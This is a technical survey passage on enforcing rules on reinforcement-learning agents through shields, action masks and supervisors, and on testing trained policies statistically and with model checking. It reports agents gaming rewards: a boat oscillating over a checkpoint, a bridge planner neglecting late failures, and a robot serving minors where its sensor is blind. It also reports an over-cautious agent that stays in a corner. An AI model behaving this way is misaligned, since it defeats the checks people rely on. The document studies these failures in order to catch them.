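With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the unavoidable risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not guarantee that the total risk stays below a chosen limit. One of its examples can be applied to a delivery robot with an unavoidable 10% risk of a violation. The robot can take two shortcuts, each with a further 10% risk. The total risk is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ with one shortcut and $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$ with both. If the host's limit is 0.2, the robot may take only one. The $\delta$-shield allows both, because it checks each shortcut separately and $0.5 \times 0.19$ is less than the unavoidable risk of 0.1.

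A shield that remembers the first shortcut can solve this case, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. Suppose chance sends the robot to one of two tables, each with probability 1/2. At either table it can serve juice, which is safe, or wine, which is certain to break the rule. The probability of breaking the rule must not exceed 0.5. A robot that would serve wine at only one of the tables, whichever it is, stays within this limit, but one that would serve wine at both exceeds it.

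Now the robot is at the first table and reaches for the wine. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block wine at the second table on other evenings, which interferes with the other acceptable agent. Whether the robot is within the limit depends on what it would have done at the table it did not visit, which the shield cannot observe. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with an acceptable one.

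Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up the avoidable risk that the agent has taken on so far, with each part weighted by the probability of reaching that point:

$$\sum_{k} P(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big]$$

Here $P(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to step $k$. The shield intervenes when the sum would exceed the limit minus the unavoidable risk. For the two shortcuts, this budget is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it, and the second would use another $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, so the shield blocks the second. But it allows wine at both tables, since each adds only 0.5. The pessimistic shield assumes worst-case risk on the paths not taken. It always stays within the limit, but in experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

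As a middle option, a designer can decide in advance where the agent may take risks, for example by allowing wine only at the first table. Heck and colleagues build such shields automatically by starting from a classical shield and adding choices the agent has proposed, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These shields were much less restrictive in their tests, but they can require a large record of past choices.

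All these calculations need transition probabilities. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler et al., 2022) describes earlier work by Pranger and colleagues that updates the probabilities from the agent's observed behaviour and computes a new shield at regular intervals. Tappler's team also learn the structure of the model from observations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work. Like any learned model, a learned shield may miss dangers that have not yet appeared in the data.

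### When the shield cannot see everything

A shield may not have access to the exact state of the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that tracks the belief support, the set of all states consistent with what has happened so far. The shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state in that set. Suppose a shield at the party cannot detect guests' ages. Its belief support always contains both "adult" and "minor", so it blocks beer for everybody, even if only one guest in a thousand is a minor.

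This method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. For a pure prohibition, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it omits none that do. If the agent must also reach a goal, the set of possible transitions has to be exactly right. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield for a pure prohibition can block every action, so their shields also keep the agent out of situations from which it could no longer reach its goal. The shield cannot force the agent to reach the goal, but an agent that keeps trying all allowed actions will eventually do so, though there is no limit on how long this takes.

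### Rules about the past, one per action

*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler way to block actions that keeps the bolt's separate sensors. The same team called the method *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* in an earlier workshop paper. The designer writes one formula per action, and the agent may take an action only while that action's formula is true. A component called a mask evaluates the formulas from its own fluents.

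The formulas use a logic that looks backwards, PPLTL (pure-past linear temporal logic). "Yesterday $\varphi$", written $\ominus\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ was true one step ago. "$\varphi_1$ since $\varphi_2$", written $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{S}\,\varphi_2$, means that $\varphi_2$ was true at some step up to now and $\varphi_1$ has been true at every step after it. "Once $\varphi$" is short for $\text{true}\;\mathcal{S}\,\varphi$. For the party, Varricchione's team restrict only the action "serve":

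$$\bigvee_{g}\Big[\text{at}_g \land \Big(\big(\text{snack} \land \lnot\text{once}(\text{fed}_g)\big) \lor \big(\text{drink} \land \lnot\text{once}(\text{served}_g) \land \lnot(\text{minor}_g \land \text{alcohol})\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The robot may serve a snack to a guest $g$ if it is at $g$ and holding a snack, and $g$ has not had one yet. The same rule applies to drinks, except that the robot may not serve alcohol to a minor.

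The mask does not have to store the history, because the truth of "since" follows from the present and the step before:

$$\varphi_1\,\mathcal{S}\,\varphi_2 \;\equiv\; \varphi_2 \lor \big(\varphi_1 \land \ominus(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{S}\,\varphi_2)\big)$$

One stored bit per subformula is therefore enough, so the number of possible states is at most exponential in the length of the formulas. Automata built from formulas about the future can be doubly exponential. For the serving limits, though, the two approaches need about the same number of states. With ten guests, the mask needs 20 bits to record who has had what. That gives about a million combinations, nearly the same number as for the two automata in the bolt.

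Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under a mask needs only the agent's own state $s$ and the mask's bits $v$, and that masking removes no policy that follows the mask's rules. The bits in $v$ include the fluents themselves, such as whether each guest is a minor. The theorem therefore avoids the hidden assumption in De Giacomo's proof, but it does so by giving the agent access to facts it couldn't see under the original bolt. If the designer gives the agent only the list of allowed actions, the agent still can't break the rules, but it may no longer find the best policy.

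They also prove that masks can express everything shields can. The mask has to read the state of the shield's abstraction as a fluent, and each action's formula encodes the states in which the shield would allow that action. Writing such a mask therefore requires someone to have already built the model and solved the game.

### When a mask leaves no safe action

A mask enforces the host's rule only if the designer has chosen the right formulas for it. Choosing them is easy when an action breaks the rule immediately, as serving wine to a minor does. It is harder when the violation comes later, because the designer then has to do the planning that a shield does automatically.

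The water tank is a good example. Varricchione and colleagues take the thresholds 93 and 4 from Alshiekh's shield and print the formulas

$$\varphi_{\text{open}} = \text{level} \le 93 \,\land\, (\text{closed} \to \ominus\text{closed} \land \ominus\ominus\text{closed})$$

$$\varphi_{\text{close}} = \text{level} \ge 4 \,\land\, (\text{open} \to \ominus\text{open} \land \ominus\ominus\text{open})$$

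Suppose the controller opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. It may not choose "open" again, because the level is above 93. It may not choose "close" either, because the valve has been open for only one second. Every action is blocked. The same happens after it closes the valve at 4 litres and the level drops to 3. The mistake is that the thresholds should apply only to changing the setting, while keeping it should have looser limits:

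$$\varphi_{\text{open}} = (\text{closed} \to \text{level} \le 93 \land \ominus\text{closed} \land \ominus\ominus\text{closed}) \land (\text{open} \to \text{level} \le 97)$$

$$\varphi_{\text{close}} = (\text{open} \to \text{level} \ge 4 \land \ominus\text{open} \land \ominus\ominus\text{open}) \land (\text{closed} \to \text{level} \ge 2)$$

If the tank starts half full, the controller now always has an allowed action. A valve opened at 93 litres can stay open at 95 and 97, and the controller can close it at 99.

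Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available. Checking this for the tank requires a model of how the level changes, which masks were supposed to make unnecessary. The designer can skip the check if some harmless action is never restricted, as at the party, where the robot can always move. But if the robot picks up a beer when only minors are still waiting for drinks, and it cannot put the beer down, it can keep moving without breaking a rule but can never finish its job.

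### Supervisors and policy repair

Masks and shields work from formulas fixed in advance, whereas a normative supervisor reasons about the norms at every step. Neufeld's group introduced it in 2021 as an addition to a trained agent. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger norm can override a weaker one, works out which of the available actions comply, and the supervisor removes the rest. If no action complies, it looks for the least bad one so that the agent still has a move.

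Because the supervisor checks only the current step and the agent has never learned the norms, the agent can walk into a situation where every action breaks a norm. Neufeld and colleagues report that in a larger maze than the one in the 2026 Pac-Man study, the supervised agent still averaged 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game in two tests. Pac-Man can be trapped by ghosts closing in from both sides. A shield would exclude such states from its winning region, if one existed against ghosts that can move anywhere.

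Adam and Eiter's policy repair looks further ahead. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to search for the smallest change to the trained agent's decisions that makes it comply with the norms. Agents trained with OFTEN-DEEPRL, which makes such repairs during training, ate fewer forbidden ghosts, perhaps because an agent that trains with the corrections can learn to avoid situations that require them. Both methods cover only maintenance obligations, so they can't handle deadlines or duties that follow a breach.

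### Blocking compared with reward

Varricchione and colleagues tested a bolt and a mask on the same task, a party with four guests on a 5×5 grid. Both agents used De Giacomo's learning algorithm and settings, and each trained ten times for 4,000 episodes. The agent with the bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations per run, or about one every 24 episodes, while the mask made violations impossible. The masked agent also learned to complete all the deliveries sooner and earned a higher average reward, probably because it had fewer actions to try. The violation total doesn't separate early violations from late ones, so it is weak evidence of how the bolted agent's final policy behaves.

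Their second test concerns a boat that should sail clockwise round a track. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for reaching any of four checkpoints from the right direction. If a lap takes eight steps, it earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points, but so does moving back and forth over one checkpoint for eight steps. An ordinary agent moved back and forth and made no progress. The mask allows each direction only after certain checkpoints, for instance west only if the last one was south or east, and the masked agent sailed perfect laps. This success is due more to the designer than to learning, since the formulas nearly specify the route. As printed, the formulas are all false until the boat has touched a checkpoint, so it has to start on one.

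A large penalty can make an agent overly cautious where a shield would not. On one of Alshiekh's grids, a shielded agent reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties never did. In one of Carr's environments, an agent loses 1,000 points if a patrolling robot catches it and gains 1,000 for crossing the grid. Without a shield, it learned to stay in a corner out of the robot's reach, for a return of −100 when 991 was possible. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that treating permission as part of the reward is fundamentally flawed for learning, because whether an action is permitted is fixed, while rewards vary by chance. The paper studies tasks where checking permission is slow. In civil engineering, for example, finding out whether a design change is allowed may take long simulations, so the agent has to learn the mask.

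Blocking also helps with features the agent cannot see. At the three parties with one guest, a bolted robot without memory earned the full 0.7 only where minors had their own table. If a mask detects the guest's age in time, the robot earns 0.7 at all three, because it can serve beer whenever beer is allowed and juice otherwise. The mask gives the robot the information it needs before it chooses a drink, whereas a bolt's penalty comes after the drink has been served.

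A mask depends more than a bolt on sensors that catch every violation. At the party with separate tables, the robot still learned to serve juice to minors when the bolt detected only one violation in ten. A mask that recognises only one minor in ten lets the robot serve beer to the other nine every time, because it gives the robot no incentive to avoid doing so. Masks handle false alarms better than bolts do. If a mask mistakes one adult in twenty for a minor, that adult gets juice and the others get beer, while a bolt with the same error rate and a large penalty can lead the robot to give everybody juice.

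Carr and colleagues measured the effect of removing the shield. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each of six environments, with at most one violation possible per episode. In two variants, they kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with decreasing probability.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
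|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always had a shield has never tried the actions the shield blocks, so its value estimates for them are meaningless. Phasing the shield out lets the agent make a few mistakes and learn from them, and in this test it eliminated more than 99% of the violations that unshielded agents committed. This works only if the reward punishes violations, as it did in most of these environments. The masked robot at the party has no such penalty, so it would start serving beer to minors as soon as someone removed the mask.

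Bolts have the clearest advantage over shields when the agent cannot keep every rule. Two penalties let the merchant break the danger rule only as far as its deadline requires, whereas no shield can enforce both rules. A shield's automaton also doesn't specify what the agent should do once a rule is broken, so a shield cannot express a duty such as surrendering to bandits after entering their territory. A designer could give the shield a weaker rule, such as "enter at most one dangerous area", but would have to know beforehand how much of the original rule the agent can keep.

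The two methods can also each enforce part of a rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) uses a supervisor from control theory to block forbidden sequences of actions and an automaton with rewards for the rest of the task. In its one illustrative example, the agent learned to complete the task optimally every time. The rule "exactly one drink each" can be split in the same way, with a mask to prevent the second drink and a bolt to reward the first.

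## Checking whether a trained agent obeys

A bolt does not guarantee obedience, so somebody has to decide whether the trained robot may serve real guests. The host should first write down what would be good enough, for example "a violation at no more than one party in 1,000, with 95% confidence, and every delivery made at 95% of parties". It makes sense to test the rule first, then the sensors and finally the policy, because a clean record is weak evidence of obedience if the formula is wrong or the sensors miss violations.

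### Testing the rule on short traces

Reading a formula is a poor way to check it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of temporal constraints would guarantee that a team wins a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They tended to approve faulty constraints, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference.

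Running the automaton on traces with known answers avoids this problem. One example is the deadline duty "after a guest orders, the robot serves that guest before the kitchen closes", whose violation specification is $\Diamond(\beta \land (\lnot\alpha\;U\;\delta))$.

| Trace | Host's verdict | Automaton's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| order, serve, kitchen closes | kept | kept |
| order, nothing, kitchen closes | broken | broken |
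| order, nothing, party ends | broken | kept |
| kitchen closes, order, party ends | kept | broken, if $\delta$ means "the kitchen is closed" |
| Anna orders, Ben orders, robot serves Ben, kitchen closes | broken | kept, if $\alpha$ means "the robot serves somebody" |

The designer can fix the third trace by also making $\delta$ true at the end of the party. An order placed after closing time then counts as a violation even if $\delta$ otherwise refers only to the moment of closing, so the fourth trace still fails. Restricting $\beta$ to orders placed while the kitchen is open fixes the fourth trace. One repair can undo another, so the designer should keep the traces and rerun all of them after every change. The last trace needs a separate formula for each guest.

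Some traces should contain two violations, to check that the automaton resets and the bolt deducts two penalties. The tests should also use the program that will run in the bolt, because it may differ from the formula on paper. The printed Sapientino formula, for example, probably differs from its program.

### Testing the sensors

The labelling function needs its own test, because a violation it misses goes unpunished in training and uncounted in any evaluation that uses the same labels.

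A sensor's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the bolt's camera recognises 98% of minors, but the other 2% all sit in one dark corner, so the robot has learned to serve them beer there. If one party in fifty has a minor in that corner who orders a beer, about 200 of 10,000 test parties will include a violation that the bolt doesn't log.

The evaluation therefore needs labels from another source. In a simulator, the tester can read the guests' true ages, but the simulated camera must make the same mistakes as the real one. With a real robot, people have to check recordings of the trained robot at work. Staged violations also help, because they cover cases that the robot rarely produces. If the camera catches all of 300 varied examples, its miss rate for such examples is probably below 1%. Catching 300 pictures of the same guest would be weaker evidence because, as Li and colleagues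 point out, errors in repeated readings are correlated.

### Testing the version that will run

For the policy test, the tester stops all learning, switches off exploration and leaves the bolt connected. For a PPO agent, switching off exploration can mean either always taking the most probable action or still drawing actions from the learned probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compared the two methods for a trained agent in a version of the game Crazy Climber, where falling objects can hit the climber. The probability of ever being hit was 0 with the most probable actions and 1 with drawn actions. For each of two other agents, both methods gave the same result. The tester has to use the method the robot will use at the party.

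A tester who chooses among several trained policies by their test results must also run the chosen one on a fresh set of episodes and report that result instead. Suppose 20 policies each break the rule in 0.03% of episodes. Each has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

### How much a clean record proves

If the agent breaks the rule in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

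$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. After 10,000 episodes without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.0003 per episode. At that rate, a robot that works at 1,000 parties would have a 26% chance of at least one violation.

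When there are a few violations, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the upper limit. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) lists it among the methods for bounding the risk of failure from sampled scenarios. For $k$ episodes with a violation, the limit is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Episodes with a violation, out of 10,000 | Observed rate | Upper limit (95%) |
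|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00030 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00047 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.00078 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.00170 |

If the host tolerates violations in at most one party in 1,000, the host could accept a robot with three violations but not one with ten, even though ten is exactly one in 1,000. With three violations, the test would need about 25,800 episodes to bring the upper limit down to 0.0003. The tester should fix the number of episodes beforehand, because continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

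The formula that Goodall and Belardinelli use for sampled paths works for any violation probability, but it can require far more data than a less general formula. It requires about 20 million episodes to estimate the probability to within 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

These limits apply only to the kind of episode tested. *ROVER* (2025), which presents a method for checking robot policies against temporal rules, recorded 100 runs of a driving agent in Mario Kart. The track and conditions stayed the same, and only the agent's random choices varied. If no run broke the rule being checked, the runs would support a limit of 3% for that track under those conditions. If neither the agent nor the game involved chance, all 100 runs would be identical and would count as one.

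The episodes must also give the agent a chance to break the rule. If only 100 of 10,000 parties include a minor, a clean record shows only that the probability of a violation at such parties is at most 3%. In every test episode of *NormGym*, an agent that ignores the norm and takes the shortest path will break the norm. A tester can similarly add minors who order beer to the party and report these results separately.

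### Computing the probability from a model

Sampling can only bound the violation probability. Probabilistic model checking computes it to within a small numerical error, but requires a model of the environment. Training fixes the policy, so the policy, environment and automaton together form a Markov chain, a process in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one.

Let $x$ be a state of the world, including everything the bolt can sense, $s(x)$ the part that the agent perceives and $\ell(x)$ the fluents. The chain moves from $(x,q)$ to $(x',q')$ with probability

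$$P\big((x,q),(x',q')\big) = \sum_a \pi\big(a \mid s(x),q\big)\; T(x,a,x')\;\big[\,q' = \delta(q,\ell(x'))\,\big]$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities of the world and the square bracket is again 1 or 0. The automaton here stays in its violating state instead of resetting. The probability $u$ of ever reaching a violation is 1 in violating states and 0 in states from which no violation is possible. In all others it follows from the next step:

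$$u(x,q) = \sum_{x',q'} P\big((x,q),(x',q')\big)\,u(x',q')$$

Suppose the robot serves a table meant for adults. At each delivery it serves beer with probability 0.9, and the guest is a minor with probability 0.02, so the chance of a violation is 0.018. If there is none, the party ends with probability 0.1 and otherwise another delivery follows. Then

$$u = 0.018 + 0.982 \times 0.9\,u$$

which gives $u \approx 0.155$. The calculation needs the probability that a minor sits at this table, although the robot never perceives it. This is the link between the agent's features and the fluents that De Giacomo and colleagues could leave out of training but not out of a formal check.

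### Tools for neural policies

COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, builds such chains automatically. It starts in the initial state, gets an action from the policy, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The size of the neural network doesn't limit the method, because the tool only needs the network's output.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this check to an agent that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The full model has 156,579 states, while the chain for the trained policy has 27,856. The table compares this check with those by Gross and Spieker, whose agents drew actions at random.

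| Question | States in the chain | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent cross a busy road? | 496 | 11 seconds | 0.70 |
| Does it hit a moving obstacle within 100 steps? | 15,625 | 22 minutes | 0.84 |
| Does a falling object ever hit the climber? | 40,960 | 22 minutes | 1.00 |
| Does a bridge fail within 20 years? | 27,856 | 51 seconds | 0.0355 |

For the bridges, Storm also found that the best possible policy has a failure probability of 0, so the fault lay with the trained policy. The same calculation can show that no agent could keep a rule, in which case more training is pointless. But the best possible policy may use information that a robot with a restraining bolt lacks. The bridge model also relies on invented deterioration rates, so the 3.55% is weak evidence about real bridges.

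These chains have tens of thousands of states, far fewer than the Pac-Man maze allows. COOL-MC also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. A bolted agent can meet the memory requirement if the model includes the automaton state. The model's states also need to be labeled with fluents. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes how the tool can do this from rules that the user writes.

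Policies with memory are harder to check. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how many of a network's reachable memory states would lead to a forbidden action in a given situation. The estimate has a proven error bound, but it covers one situation at a time, so it does not give a violation rate per episode.

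When a full model is too large to check exhaustively, a tester can simulate it and let the neural network choose the actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes this approach, called deep statistical model checking. It avoids building the whole Markov chain, but the result is a statistical estimate.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes another kind of check, step-wise verification, which needs no model of the environment. For the party, the tester would fix the inputs "Anna has had a drink", "at Anna's table" and "holding a glass", and let all others vary. Software then either proves that the network never chooses "deliver" or finds a case where it does. This cannot work for the alcohol rule, because the guest's age is not an input. Exact methods can also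 be slow. On one benchmark in the survey, mapping every unsafe input took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

A policy can score almost perfectly on other measures and still break a safety requirement. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (November 2026), Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks. In one run, the model edited a network until it chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the recorded states, but the edit broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves. The model checker Storm detected the violation, and the language model repaired the network in one more round.

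### Failures that a high reward can hide

Total reward combines task performance and penalties in one number and omits anything the bolt does not detect. The tester therefore needs to measure the failures below separately.

| Failure | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The agent stalls | Share of episodes in which it finishes the task without a violation |
| It behaves badly near the end of an episode | Violation rate when it is told that the end is near, or when episodes run longer |
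| It breaks a rule that the bolt cannot see | Review of full recordings by people, and effects on others |
| Conditions change after deployment | Results under varied conditions, and continued counts in use |

The first measurement, which *NormGym* calls "joint success", detects both an agent that keeps every rule by doing nothing and one that finishes its task by breaking rules. Episodes that run out of time must count as failures, as they do in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

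The bridge agent had apparently learned to neglect the bridges towards the end of an episode. Each episode covered a 20-year planning period, and the agent received no penalty for a bridge that failed later. When Gross changed the agent's input so that it always indicated the last four years of the period, the failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%.

The bolt can't count violations of a rule if it has no fluent for them. For example, if no fluent represents blocking the kitchen door, the bolt will count no violation when a robot waits there all evening. Reviewers should therefore watch recordings without consulting the formula and note anything a host would object to. *NormGym* also measures how long the other agents take to reach their goals and how much reward they earn, which can show that a newcomer is in their way.

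To prepare for changed conditions, the tester can repeat the evaluation with new room layouts and seating habits, or change the probabilities in the model and recompute the result. Some changes will appear only in use, so the bolt should keep logging violations after training, and people should keep checking a sample of recordings. Suppose the robot completed 10,000 episodes without a violation when minors always sat at their own table, but at one real party in fifty it serves beer to a minor who sits elsewhere. If the log catches every violation, it has a 95% chance of recording at least one within the first 150 parties.
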